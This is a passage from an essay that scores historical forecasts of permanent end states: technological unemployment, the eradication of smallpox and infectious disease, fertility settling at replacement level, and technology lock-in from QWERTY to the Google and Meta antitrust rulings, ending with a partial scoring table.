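### The Triple Revolution memorandum

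Keynes gave an early definition of technological unemployment as the result of people finding ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". In March 1964 a group of American activists and academics wrote to President Lyndon Johnson to warn that such unemployment was becoming permanent. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the student leader Tom Hayden (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964).

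The revolution that mattered most to the committee was "cybernation", the combination of computers with machines that regulate themselves. The other two were in weapons and civil rights. The committee argued that cybernation would allow almost unlimited production with less and less human labour. Since most people got their income from jobs, they would be unable to buy what the machines made, and "a permanent impoverished and jobless class" was already forming.

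The committee cited figures to support this. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% throughout the 1960s, and the true number of people who wanted jobs was perhaps 8 million, twice the official count. Output per hour had been rising by more than 3.5% a year. Of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, private industry had provided only about 200,000 "through its own efforts". The committee predicted that if computers spread to services, "no significant job creation will take place in the private sector in coming years". It wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income, and proposed public works and more teachers for the transition.

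Private employers added about nine million jobs in the next five years. Unemployment fell below 4% by 1966 and stayed there for the rest of the decade. Computers did spread to services, but growth in output per hour, which the committee had expected to speed up, slowed after 1973.

The committee had mistaken weak demand for a lack of useful work. Two recessions between 1957 and 1962 had made private hiring look much worse than usual. A large tax cut had become law a month before the letter, and spending on the Vietnam War soon followed. Once customers had more money to spend, firms found plenty for people to do. The committee had considered this possibility in its memorandum but dismissed it because it believed demand could not grow fast enough.

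The prediction was more accurate about people who stop looking for work. In 1964 about 97% of American men aged 25 to 54 had a job or were looking for one, and by 2025 only about 89% did. Men without a degree account for much of the decline. Economists disagree about how much machines contributed, compared with imports, disability benefits or prison records. Over the same period, so many women took paid jobs that the share of all adults who worked rose.

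The forecast that private employers would generally stop creating jobs scores "no". The forecast of a permanent jobless class scores "partly" at most, because such a group exists but is far smaller than the committee feared.

### Leontief's horses

Wassily Leontief, who had won a Nobel prize for tracing how industries depend on each other, made a more careful version of the argument. He was already comparing workers with horses in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979), an article based on his evidence to Congress. His fullest statement is a 1983 chapter, which Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces.

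Leontief agreed that machines had been good for workers for 200 years. Steam engines and motors took over physical effort, but somebody had to control them, so workers' minds became more valuable and wages rose. Computers were different because they took over mental work as well. In principle, a machine could replace anyone whose job consisted of following specific instructions. Human workers would then become less important, as horses had when farmers bought tractors.

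He answered the standard claim that displaced workers always find something else to do by pointing to horses, which lost their jobs in transport and farming and did not find other work. No law of economics, he argued, guaranteed that they would. He also thought that accepting lower wages would not protect people's jobs for long. A farmer could have kept horses competitive for a while by feeding them less, but tractors kept improving and horses need a minimum amount of food. The economic historian Gregory Clark made the same point in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), writing that there was always a wage at which Britain's working horses could have kept their jobs, but it would not have paid for their feed.

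The collapse in the number of working horses was real and quick. These are approximate figures for the United States:

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | People in work | Share of them in farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24 million | 37 million | 31% |
| 1940 | 14 million | 48 million | 20% |
| 1960 | 3 million | 66 million | 8% |
| 2025 | Few still work | 163 million | Under 2% |

Farm workers also lost their jobs to tractors, but they or their children went to work elsewhere. The horse industry estimates that the country still has more than six million horses, kept mostly for riding, racing and company.

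The fact that past machines raised the demand for human labour does not show that the next ones will, because demand for horses also grew for decades before it fell. American farms had about five million horses and mules in 1850. Their numbers grew about fivefold over the next 65 years, well into the age of steam, because railways brought more goods to town and horses had to haul them to and from the station. In 1900 an optimist could have pointed out that people had been wrongly predicting the end of the horse since the first locomotives.

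### New work

People moved into jobs that had hardly existed before. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured how many, using the US Census Bureau's index of tens of thousands of job titles. Bureau staff add a title when enough people write in one that does not match an existing one. To find new titles, Autor and colleagues compared each edition with the one before and removed titles that were only rewordings. The new titles included "airplane designer" in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010.

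By one estimate, about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles introduced since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

The estimate is rough because the bureau does not count how many people hold each title. If 60 of an occupation's 100 titles are new, Autor and colleagues assume that 60% of its workers do new work. They checked this against the 1940 census, for which they had people's own descriptions of their jobs. The number of workers in new titles rose with the share of new titles, but less than one for one, so the method may overstate new work in occupations with many new titles. Some new titles also describe old activities, such as pouring wine in restaurants, which people did long before 2010.

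Autor and colleagues also matched job descriptions to the text of American patents. Some patents, such as those for mail-sorting machines, resembled the tasks that workers did. These patents reduced employment and led to no new job titles. Others resembled what an occupation produced, such as better solar cells, and led to new job titles and more employment.

So whether new work appears when machines take over old work depends on what people invent. The job-destroying effect of automation seems to have grown stronger since 1980, while the job-creating effect of other inventions has not, though Autor and colleagues caution that their measures are too crude to settle this. Before 1980, many new jobs were in factories and offices at middling pay. Since then, most have been in well-paid professions or in badly paid services for people who did not go to college.

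### What protected people

Horses were valued for their muscle, and once engines could pull ploughs and delivery vans more cheaply, there was not enough other work for them. A farm worker could also read instructions, mend a fence, calm a child or learn to type, and no machine of the twentieth century could do all of these. Leontief expected computers to remove this advantage in everything except creative imagination, from which he thought only a few people could earn a living.

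Rising demand was just as important. When machines make food cheap, people spend the savings on something else, and if producing it takes human labour, jobs move instead of disappearing. Leontief accepted this and called it a lateral shift into services. He thought the shift would slow once services made up 60, 70 or even 90% of output, and that job losses from automation would then outweigh it. Services now provide roughly 80% of American output, so the economy is still within his range.

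These two conditions kept people employed. Ownership and political power mattered more for what happened to people without work. A horse's owner paid for its oats only as long as its work covered the expense, then sold it for slaughter and bred no replacement. Workers own their labour and can take it to another employer or another city, and many also own a house or a pension. Leontief wrote that things would have turned out very differently "had horses had an opportunity to vote", and that Congress might have put 20 million of them out to pasture on the defence budget.

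Britain's handloom weavers show what can happen to people with little of this protection. They numbered about 240,000 in 1820 and about 43,000 by 1850, after the power loom had taken over. Their earnings fell by more than half well before most of them left the trade. They owned little except a loom that was losing its value, almost none of them could vote, and Parliament rejected their petitions for a minimum wage. But Britain's factories and railways were hiring, and the weavers' children mostly found other work. Working people later got the vote, and with it state pensions and unemployment insurance, which Leontief saw as the beginnings of a system for paying people whose labour was no longer needed.

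Leontief did not expect any of this to happen quickly. In a 1986 book, Leontief and Duchin concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy managed the transition well, and no such unemployment occurred. The number of Americans in work rose from about 101 million in 1983 to 163 million in 2025. Population growth explains only part of this rise, because the share of 25- to 54-year-olds with a job also rose, from about 74% to 80%. Leontief was right that workers' share of national income would come under pressure. In the United States it has fallen by several percentage points since the 1980s, although economists disagree about how to measure it.

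What he forecast has not happened so far, but he set no deadline. The years since 1983 are weak evidence against his forecast, because he was predicting what would happen once machines could do most mental work, and for most of that time they could not. People who now expect AI to end the economic value of human labour are mostly claiming that machines will soon be able to do that work.

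## The end of infectious disease and of population growth

The end of a disease is easier to date than the end of human work would be, because cases can fall to zero and somebody can record the last one. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, whose rash appeared in October 1977.

### Smallpox

In *The origin of the vaccine inoculation* (1801), Edward Jenner, the English doctor who introduced vaccination, predicted that the practice would finally wipe out smallpox. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and History Hit's *Edward Jenner* says he "was proved right". Thomas Jefferson, then US president, was just as confident. In a letter meant for Jenner, dated May 14, 1806 and published by Monticello, he wrote that "future nations will know by history only" that smallpox had existed.

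Neither man gave a date, so the long wait doesn't count against them. The forecast scores "yes" for arrival and "still standing" for persistence. Jenner was also mostly right about the mechanism, although he thought one vaccination protected a person for life, when the protection actually fades over the years. Mass vaccination alone was also not enough in crowded countries. When WHO stepped up its campaign in 1967, more than ten million people a year were still catching smallpox. Its teams then searched for every case, isolated the patient and vaccinated everyone nearby, until the virus stopped spreading.

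The smallpox campaign succeeded because the disease was unusually easy to eradicate. The virus infected only humans, so it had nowhere to survive after the last patient recovered. The Rockefeller Foundation had tried to eradicate yellow fever from the Americas, but in the 1930s researchers found that monkeys carried it too. Smallpox survivors were also immune for many years, usually for life, and did not go on carrying the virus, whereas people can catch malaria repeatedly. Almost everyone who caught smallpox got an unmistakable rash, so health workers could go from village to village with a photograph and ask who had seen it. Polio is much harder to find, because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. Governments agreed in 1988 to end polio by 2000, but it was still spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025.

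The lack of an animal host also explains why smallpox has stayed eradicated. Most countries had stopped routine vaccination by the early 1980s, and the disease did not return because there were no cases left anywhere to start an outbreak. Measles returns to a country when parents stop vaccinating their children, because there are always cases somewhere.

The remaining ways smallpox could return all involve human activity. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died of smallpox that had probably escaped from a laboratory in the same building. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, now officially hold the virus, but in 2014 American government scientists found forgotten vials of it in a storeroom. Destroying every sample would not rule out another laboratory escape, because scientists have learned to make viruses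 from their genetic sequences. An outbreak would also spread more easily than in 1977, because few people under 50 have had the vaccine. Several governments keep stocks of vaccine for that reason.

The absence of smallpox is therefore close to an absorbing state in nature, although people could still bring the disease back. The mechanism is better evidence of this natural stability than the length of the record. If smallpox had a 2% chance of returning each year, there would still be a 37% chance that it would not have returned in the 49 years since Maalin's case.

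### Infectious disease as a whole

By the early 1970s, antibiotics and vaccines had reduced infectious disease so much that some scientists expected it to fade away. The epidemiologist Abdel Omran gave the idea its best-known form in *The Epidemiologic Transition* (1971), which divided history into three ages. In the age of pestilence and famine, life expectancy was between 20 and 40 years. In the age of receding pandemics, epidemics became rarer and life expectancy rose to about 50. In the third and final age, people mostly die of heart disease, cancer and other "degenerative and man-made diseases", and the death rate keeps falling until it levels off.

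The virologist Macfarlane Burnet, a Nobel laureate, and the microbiologist David White wrote in the 1972 edition of *Natural History of Infectious Disease* that the most likely forecast about the future of infectious disease was that it would be "very dull". They added that some dangerous new disease might emerge without warning, but said that nothing of the sort had happened in the past fifty years. That period began just after the influenza pandemic of 1918–20, which killed tens of millions of people.

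HIV was already spreading in central Africa when these predictions were made. American doctors described the first cases of AIDS in 1981, and the disease has since killed about 44 million people. Bacteria became resistant to one antibiotic after another because each drug kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Resistant infections directly caused an estimated 1.27 million deaths in 2019. COVID-19 led to roughly 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, by WHO's estimate, and cut life expectancy worldwide by 1.8 years.

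Even so, most of the improvement that impressed Omran, Burnet and White has lasted. Infectious diseases killed about 797 of every 100,000 Americans in 1900 and 36 in 1980. AIDS helped push the rate up to about 63 in 1995, and COVID-19 alone killed about 125 of every 100,000 in 2021, but the death rate from infectious disease stayed far below its 1900 level in both epidemics.

Burnet and White's forecast scores "partly" for arrival, since rich countries did have a quiet decade, and "ended" for persistence. Omran's forecast needs two scores. Chronic disease has replaced infections as the main cause of death in most of the world, and that shift has lasted, despite an interruption for COVID-19. But the death rate did not level off where he expected. It seemed to have done so in 1971, when American death rates had improved little for two decades. Then deaths from heart disease began to fall quickly,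 and US life expectancy rose from under 71 years in 1970 to nearly 79 in 2019. In 1986 the researchers Jay Olshansky and Brian Ault added a fourth stage to Omran's three, in which people die of the same chronic diseases but at older ages.

The broad forecast was much riskier than Jenner's because new infectious diseases can emerge even after medicine has defeated the known ones. Eradicating smallpox meant stopping one virus that lived only in people. For infectious disease to become permanently dull, medicine would have to keep up with every microbe that evolves resistance and every animal virus that begins to spread between humans.

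### A forecast that nobody made

William Stewart, US Surgeon General from 1965 to 1969, is better known for this mistake than Burnet and White, but he does not appear to have made it. For decades, writers on new diseases have quoted him as saying that it was "time to close the book on infectious diseases". Spellberg and Taylor-Blake (2013), in *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart*, searched newspapers, medical journals and congressional records for the remark and found no source.

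According to one best-selling book, US Surgeon General William Stewart told state health officers in a 1967 speech that it was time to close the book on infectious disease. But Stewart said in that speech that "warning flags are still flying in the communicable disease field". The story probably grew out of a speech he gave at Johns Hopkins University in 1968. In it, he argued that public health could no longer measure its progress by microbiology alone and had to turn to chronic illness, but he also said that infections would always require "a vigilant effort".

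Speakers at a 1989 conference on emerging viruses, which Stewart did not attend, cited him as an example of complacency. One of the organisers later cited an informant who had only heard about the speech from others. The New York Times paraphrased the remark as told at the conference. Later that month Newsday printed it as a direct quotation and said Stewart had made it to Congress. The Newsday reporter then wrote the best-selling book, which changed the date from 1969 to 1967 and the setting from Congress to the health officers' meeting. When a government historian asked Stewart about the remark, he could not remember whether he had made it.

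Spellberg and Taylor-Blake cite others who thought medicine had beaten infectious disease, including a Nobel laureate and the dean of a medical school, in statements from 1948 to the mid-1980s. They therefore don't conclude that the complacency was a myth, though most of those people expressed it less memorably. A line can become shorter, more confident and more wrong as people repeat it, so a collection of failed forecasts may include some that nobody made.

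### Where births were supposed to settle

The fall in deaths from infection led demographers to predict another final state, in which the population stops growing. In the theory of the demographic transition, better food, sanitation and medicine first lower the death rate, and the population grows quickly because parents keep having large families. Later, parents have fewer children because they see that most of them survive, and because they move to cities, where children cost more and earn less. Births and deaths then come back into balance.

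For the population to level off, fertility has to settle near the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman. Fertility here means the number of children a woman would have if she went through life at the current year's birth rates for each age. Two children replace their parents, and the extra 0.1 makes up for girls who die young and for the slight surplus of boys at birth. The replacement level is higher where more children die, and was 2.7 in the least developed countries in the early 2000s.

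For decades the United Nations built an end to population growth into its projections. The Population Reference Bureau (PRB 2002) explains that the UN assumed fertility in most countries would rise or fall to about 2.1 children per woman. The assumption guaranteed that growth would end, the public could easily understand a two-child family, and the UN did not have to say which countries would shrink. These were good reasons to choose a convenient number, but they had nothing to do with why couples have children.

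Fertility in the industrial countries as a group had fallen below 2.1 by the early 1970s and to about 1.7 by the early 1990s, according to the National Academies' *Beyond Six Billion* (2000). The UN went on projecting a recovery for most of that time, and gave up the replacement level in stages:

| UN edition | Long-run assumption about fertility |
|---|---|
| 1996 | About 2.1 in both richer and poorer countries |
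| 1998 | About 1.8 on average in richer countries, still about 2.1 in poorer ones |
| 2002 | 1.85 in most developing countries too |
| 2010 | Back to 2.1 everywhere, but for most low-fertility countries only after 2100 |
| 2012 | A different level for each country, based partly on its own history |

For the world as a whole, the break with the assumption of replacement-level fertility came in 2002. At a meeting in New York that March, Sabine Henning of the UN said that demographers had until recently expected the transition to end in "a stable state", with fertility constant at replacement level. The UN Population Division's *Report of the Expert Group Meeting on Completing the Fertility Transition* records that she called the change in thinking momentous. But *Population to 2300*, which the UN based on its 2002 figures, still extended the projections by centuries to allow for "eventual stabilization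 of the population in at least one scenario". In 2010 the UN returned to replacement level, which its *World Population Prospects* for 2012 describes as a "more normative assumption", meaning that it rested less on evidence.

Demographers were right that fertility would fall. World fertility dropped from over five children per woman in the 1960s to around 2.25 in 2023, according to the Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*. The UN's projections of total population were also good. In 1958 it projected about 6.3 billion people in 2000, and the actual population was about 6.1 billion.

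The world average fertility rate is now very close to the replacement level of 2.1, but only because it is passing that level as it falls and because countries far above it offset those far below. More than two-thirds of people live in countries below replacement. Mexican women had about seven children each in 1970, about two in 2014 and 1.6 in 2023, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*. *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think* (Pielke 2025) cites rates of 1.48 for Turkey, 1.44 for Iran and 1.06 for Colombia. South Korea's rate reached 0.72 in 2023 before rising slightly. As a forecast of where fertility would settle, replacement level scores "no" for arrival, and its persistence can't be scored.

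In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick say they think world fertility is probably already below replacement. They studied trends in 236 countries and territories since 1950. After removing the movement common to all of them, they found that 219 had a downward trend of their own and none was levelling off. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that the two economists expect the world's population to peak in 2056, about three decades before the UN does. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

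### Recovery, a low plateau or further decline

Demographers now disagree about what will follow the fall in fertility. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) compares the main forecasts for 2100. The UN expects world fertility of about 1.8 children per woman, the Wittgenstein Centre in Vienna about 1.7, and the Global Burden of Disease project 1.59.

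Those who expect some recovery can point out that fertility has risen from low levels before. In 1938, when Alvin Hansen warned of lasting stagnation partly because population growth was slowing, American women were having little more than two children each. By 1957 they were having more than three and a half. In much of southern and eastern Europe, fertility fell below 1.3 children per woman in the 1990s and then rose. Part of that fall occurred because women were having children later. If women who would have had a baby at 25 wait until 30, there are fewer births in the meantime, even if each woman ends up with as many children as before.

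In the UN's model, low fertility gradually rises back towards a long-run level. Its designers first estimated this phase from 21 countries where fertility had already risen, 19 of them in Europe. That sample left out countries where fertility had not risen, and it was too early to tell whether the rises would last. Ciganda and colleagues found that by 2006 fertility had been below 1.5 children per woman in 55 countries and territories. It later rose by at least 0.2 in 40 of them, but in 32 of those 40 it has since dropped below 1.5 again.

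They also trained a neural network on the fertility histories of 230 countries and territories, without building in any assumption that fertility should recover or where it should settle. In tests on past data, it predicted fifteen years ahead as accurately as the UN's model. It learned that fertility tends to rise a little from the lowest levels and fall from higher ones, settling at about 1.5 children per woman. On this evidence, very low fertility will become more common by 2038, but the lowest levels will not fall much further. The forecast ends in 2038, however, and few countries have had such low fertility for long, so 1.5 could be another temporary level.

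Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect that modern life itself keeps fertility down, because it makes a third child expensive and childlessness easier to choose. This is still a conjecture, but it would explain how a society in which two children are normal can end up well below replacement. If a fifth of women have no children and the rest have two each, the average is 1.6. To reach the replacement rate of 2.1, mothers would need to average more than 2.6 children, so a large share of them would have to have three or more.

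Long before this, some demographers had stopped expecting fertility to settle at the same level everywhere. Basten, Sobotka and Zeman (2013), in *Future Fertility in Low Fertility Countries*, surveyed more than 170 experts and concluded that fertility was unlikely to converge on replacement level around the world. They thought it more plausible that countries would continue to differ, with East Asia and Russia staying below 1.5 children per woman until at least 2050.

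A constant fertility rate would eventually stabilize the population only if it were at replacement level. At 1.5 children per woman and without migration, each generation is about 30% smaller than the one before, so the number of births halves roughly every two generations.

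## Technologies and firms said to be locked in for good

The economist Brian Arthur explained why a market might settle on one technology and stay there. His model is best known from a 1989 article, but he had already worked it out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

### Arthur's model

Two new technologies compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and half naturally prefer one technology and half the other. Each buyer picks whichever is worth more to them at that moment and then keeps it. A technology becomes more valuable as more people use it, for example because its makers learn from experience and improve it.

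Suppose farmers are replacing their horses with either a red tractor or a blue one. Half of them prefer red by £250, and the other half prefer blue by the same amount. Each tractor already sold adds £100 to the value of its make, because parts and mechanics become easier to find. If red is two sales ahead, its lead is worth £200, so a farmer who prefers blue still buys blue. If red is three ahead, its lead is worth £300, so every farmer from then on buys red, including those who prefer blue.

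| Red's lead in sales | What a farmer who prefers blue buys | Chance that red takes the market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blue | 50% |
| 1 | Blue | 67% |
| 2 | Blue | 83% |
| 3 | Red | 100% |

Until one make is three sales ahead, each sale is equally likely to go to either make. The market takes nine sales on average to settle, and has about a 6% chance of still being open after 21. Someone who knew every farmer's preferences could predict that one make would win, but not which one, because that depends on who happens to arrive first.

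The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose instead that every farmer at first values red £250 more than blue, but each blue sale would add £200 to blue's value while each red sale adds only £100 to red's. The first farmer buys red, and so does everyone else. From the fourth farmer on, each would have been better off if all the earlier ones had bought blue, but no farmer had a reason to be the first to buy it.

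Arthur calls the thresholds "absorbing barriers" because the market in the model can never cross back over one. This holds only while the payoff rule stays the same and there are just two technologies. If a dealer starts stocking parts for both makes, red's lead is worth nothing, and farmers who like blue go back to buying it. Arthur also notes that two technologies can share a market if the gains from extra users level off. If parts stopped getting easier to find after two sales, red's lead would never be worth more than £200, and some farmers would still buy blue.

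A third technology can also end the lock-in. After 12 red sales, a farmer who prefers red values a red tractor at £1,450 more than a basic one that nobody else owns. The next buyer would therefore choose an electric tractor worth £1,500 more than the basic one, even if nobody else owned an electric one. VHS video tapes had almost entirely beaten the rival Betamax format by the end of the 1980s, but DVDs then replaced tapes, and streaming replaced most DVDs.

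### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which has lasted much longer than VHS. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the layout to early typewriters, whose metal arms jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. The inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jamming, and the gunmaker Remington bought the manufacturing rights in 1873. By 1880 there were probably only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rivals soon sold typewriters that did not need the layout. One alternative put DHIATENSOR in the main row, ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

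David attributed QWERTY's victory to touch typing, which came in the late 1880s and which people first learned on Remington machines. Employers wanted machines that typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that employers had. Changing a machine's keyboard was also becoming cheap for manufacturers, while retraining a typist was expensive, so the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY between 1895 and 1905. David concluded that the industry had standardised "on the wrong system", because August Dvorak's keyboard, patented in the 1930s, was faster. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had found that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days.

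Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse. They retold their case for a wider audience in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), after tracking down a copy of the Navy study. In that study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while 18 given extra training on QWERTY gained 28%. But the Navy compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests alone cut QWERTY's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, had reportedly run the experiment himself.

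A later test for the US government was much less favourable to Dvorak. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speeds. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also found that QWERTY had faced real competition early on. In 1889, for example, a typist on a non-QWERTY machine typed 142 words a minute in a five-minute demonstration.

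The economist Neil Kay defends David in *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), pointing out that studies Liebowitz and Margolis themselves cite found Dvorak faster, by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. Gains this small would explain why few typists switch. If retraining takes 100 hours and makes someone 5% faster, they have to type for about 2,000 hours to recover the time. Dvorak could therefore be slightly better for a beginner and still not be worth learning for anyone who already types. The evidence does not support the popular story that the market shut out a far better keyboard.

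Predicting whether QWERTY would last did not require settling this dispute. It has been the standard layout for about 130 years. Computers made changing the layout almost free because typists no longer needed new machines, but they still had to retrain their fingers. Phones gave designers another chance to replace it, since people type on them with their thumbs. Smithsonian Magazine's *The QWERTY Keyboard Will Never Die* reports that the layout has stayed largely the same, despite challengers designed for phones. Dictation may be a bigger threat to QWERTY than another keyboard, because it lets people write without typing.

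### IBM and Microsoft

IBM kept its dominant position in large computers while the job they did became less important, rather than losing that position to a rival that did the job better. It had roughly 70% of the market when the US government sued it in 1969. The government wanted to break up the company because it did not expect competition to end its dominance. Customers had written their programs for IBM machines and would have had to rewrite them to switch. The government dropped the case in 1982.

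IBM never lost the market for large computers to a rival, but smaller machines took over much of the work those computers had done. IBM launched a successful personal computer in 1981, but it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and other firms soon used the same parts to make compatible machines. IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993. It still makes most of the world's mainframes, and most of the largest banks still use them.

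Microsoft was the next firm that seemed impossible to dislodge. In 1999 a federal judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, found that Windows ran at least 95% of personal computers with Intel-compatible processors, and that its share was persistent and still growing. The mechanism was close to Arthur's. Programmers wrote for Windows because most people used it, and people bought Windows because it had the most programs. Jackson ordered the company broken up in 2000, but an appeals court overturned the order a year later.

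Windows still runs about seven in ten desktop and laptop computers. But Microsoft started behind in the new market for phones, where the same mechanism worked against it because programmers wrote for the iPhone and Google's Android instead. By one count of web traffic, Android overtook Windows in 2017. Microsoft remains one of the world's most valuable companies, partly because it moved into renting out computing power. Forecasts that Windows would dominate have held up well for personal computers but not for computing as a whole.

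Liebowitz and Margolis cited Windows replacing DOS, an earlier operating system, as evidence that markets do abandon old standards. But Microsoft made both systems and kept its customers when DOS disappeared. Those customers gave up very little, because Windows ran DOS programs on the same hardware.

### MySpace

In 2007 MySpace was the largest social network and seemed secure. The market researcher John Barrett compared it to a telephone company in *MySpace Is a Natural Monopoly*, an opinion piece for TechNewsWorld. A network is more useful when more people are on it, and Barrett argued that few people would bother to keep up a profile on several. In an August 2006 survey, 70% of users of Yahoo 360, a rival, also used other networks, particularly MySpace. Barrett reported the same pattern for Facebook. He expected the rivals to end up in niches while MySpace became "the only site of significance".

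Facebook's share of visits to social networks rose from 10.59% to 16.03% in about a year, according to Silicon Republic's *MySpace scrabbles to hold top position*, although MySpace's members still visited more often and stayed longer. Facebook overtook MySpace worldwide in 2008 and in the United States in 2009. News Corporation, which had bought MySpace's parent company for $580 million in 2005, sold MySpace for about $35 million in 2011.

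Barrett's survey also gave evidence against lock-in. If most Facebook users also had a MySpace page, people could evidently join a second network without leaving the first. Unlike Arthur's farmers, who choose a tractor once and keep it, MySpace users could try Facebook for free and move over gradually as their friends did. The total number of users also mattered less than Barrett supposed. Facebook began in universities, where a student's friends might all be on it even though MySpace was far bigger.

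MySpace did become dominant, so it scores "yes" for arrival, but it scores "ended" for persistence because a rival did the same thing better. Wilkinson and Thelwall, in *Social network site changes over time*, note that Friendster, MySpace and Facebook were each the most popular network in turn. Barrett was closer to the truth in expecting one network to dominate, because Facebook did so for years. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* page gives Facebook and MySpace as an example of how a firm that gets ahead can lock in a market. MySpace got ahead first, but its lead was evidently too small to lock in the market, and nobody in 2007 knew how big a lead would have been enough.

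### Meta in court

In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook's owner, now called Meta, for buying Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly. The FTC defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left Snapchat as the main rival. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC because it had not proved that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, whether or not it had one in the past.

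Boasberg ruled against the FTC because Facebook and Instagram faced new rivals. He found that Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. They mostly watched videos from strangers, as they did on TikTok and YouTube, and they readily switched between these apps. He concluded that counting TikTok alone as a competitor was enough to defeat the FTC's case. AI mattered mainly as the software that picks videos for each user, and he did not rely on competition from chatbots.

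In terms of Arthur's model, the payoffs had changed. A person who wants to see a cousin's wedding photos has to use the same app as the cousin, but people can enjoy TikTok without having friends on it. Facebook's large lead in users therefore became less of an advantage. Even so, no rival has replaced Facebook as a way to keep up with friends and family, and about 3.5 billion people a day use at least one of Meta's apps. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

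### Google in court

Google had already lost its case in 2024, when Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in web search, partly by paying phone makers, mobile networks and browser companies to make it the default. These payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021, and an Apple executive accepted that they had discouraged Apple from building its own search engine. Arthur's model leaves out such strategies, because nobody in it owns a technology or can pay people to adopt it. Google's dominance rested on a good product and the search data it had collected, but it also had to spend heavily to keep rivals away from the best places to reach users.

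Judge Mehta set the remedies for Google's search monopoly in the *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of the US District Court for the District of Columbia. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he let it keep its Chrome browser and continue paying for default placement.

AI influenced only some of these decisions. Mehta refused to force a sale of Chrome because Google had not used it to break the law. He allowed the payments mainly because a ban could hurt phone makers and browser companies, and might put the maker of Firefox out of business. Without the payments, many of them would probably still keep Google as the default because it was the best search engine, and Google would save billions. But he also wrote that the payments were easier to accept now that AI companies had the money and technology to compete, which gave him "hope" that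 Google would not simply outbid a better product. He applied the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's AI app, Gemini, so that Google could not extend its dominance from search to chatbots in the same way.

There was still little evidence that AI was displacing search. Google searches through Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. Google estimated that ChatGPT handled 1.2 billion queries a day in March 2025, compared with 140 million for Gemini. But people rarely used chatbots to shop or to find a particular website, and AI-written summaries at the top of Google's results had increased its American searches by 1.5–2%. Mehta found that no existing rival had taken market share from Google and that chatbots were "not yet close to replacing" search engines.

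Boasberg could point to rivals that already took up much of people's time, but Mehta was relying partly on rivals that might do so later. *US judge bets AI arms race will displace Google search monopoly* (Vasant, 2025) describes Mehta's ruling as resting on that hope. *US Court's Remedies Not Enough Given Google Can Continue to Pay* (Sharma, 2025) calls the ruling a win for Google, since the payments that protected its position can continue.

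The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) filed its final judgment against Google on 5 December, and both sides have since appealed. Google still handles most of the world's web searches. The remedies are due to last six years, and Judge Mehta said he was prepared to reconsider a ban on payments if the remedies do not substantially restore competition.

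## What the record adds up to, and how long a state must last to count

Twenty-three forecasts of a final state in politics, war, the economy, health and technology are scored below. A dash means that the state never arrived or that nobody can score its persistence.

| Predicted state | Forecaster and date | Arrived? | Lasted? | Did the mechanism work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox gone | Jenner, 1801 | Yes | Still standing | Yes |
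| Communism | Marx and Engels, 1848; Soviet party, 1961 | No | – | Partly |
| An economy that stops growing | Mill, 1848 | Not yet | – | Open |
| No more great-power wars | Bloch, 1899 | No | – | Partly |
| Permanently high share prices | Fisher, 1929 | Partly | Ended | Partly |
| The economic problem solved | Keynes, 1930 | Partly | Still standing | Partly |
| Lasting stagnation | Hansen, 1938 | Yes | Ended | No |
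| Three super-states | Burnham, 1941 | No | – | No |
| A nuclear standoff without a great war | Orwell, 1945 | Yes | Still standing | Partly |
| World government or ruin within years | Russell, 1947 | No | – | No |
| World government eventually | Einstein, 1947 | Not yet | – | Open |
| Pluralistic industrialism | Kerr and others, 1960 | Partly | – | Partly |
| A stable order of two superpowers | Waltz, 1964 | Yes | Ended | Partly |
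| No new private jobs | Triple Revolution committee, 1964 | No | – | No |
| A last age of chronic disease | Omran, 1971 | Partly | Still standing | Partly |
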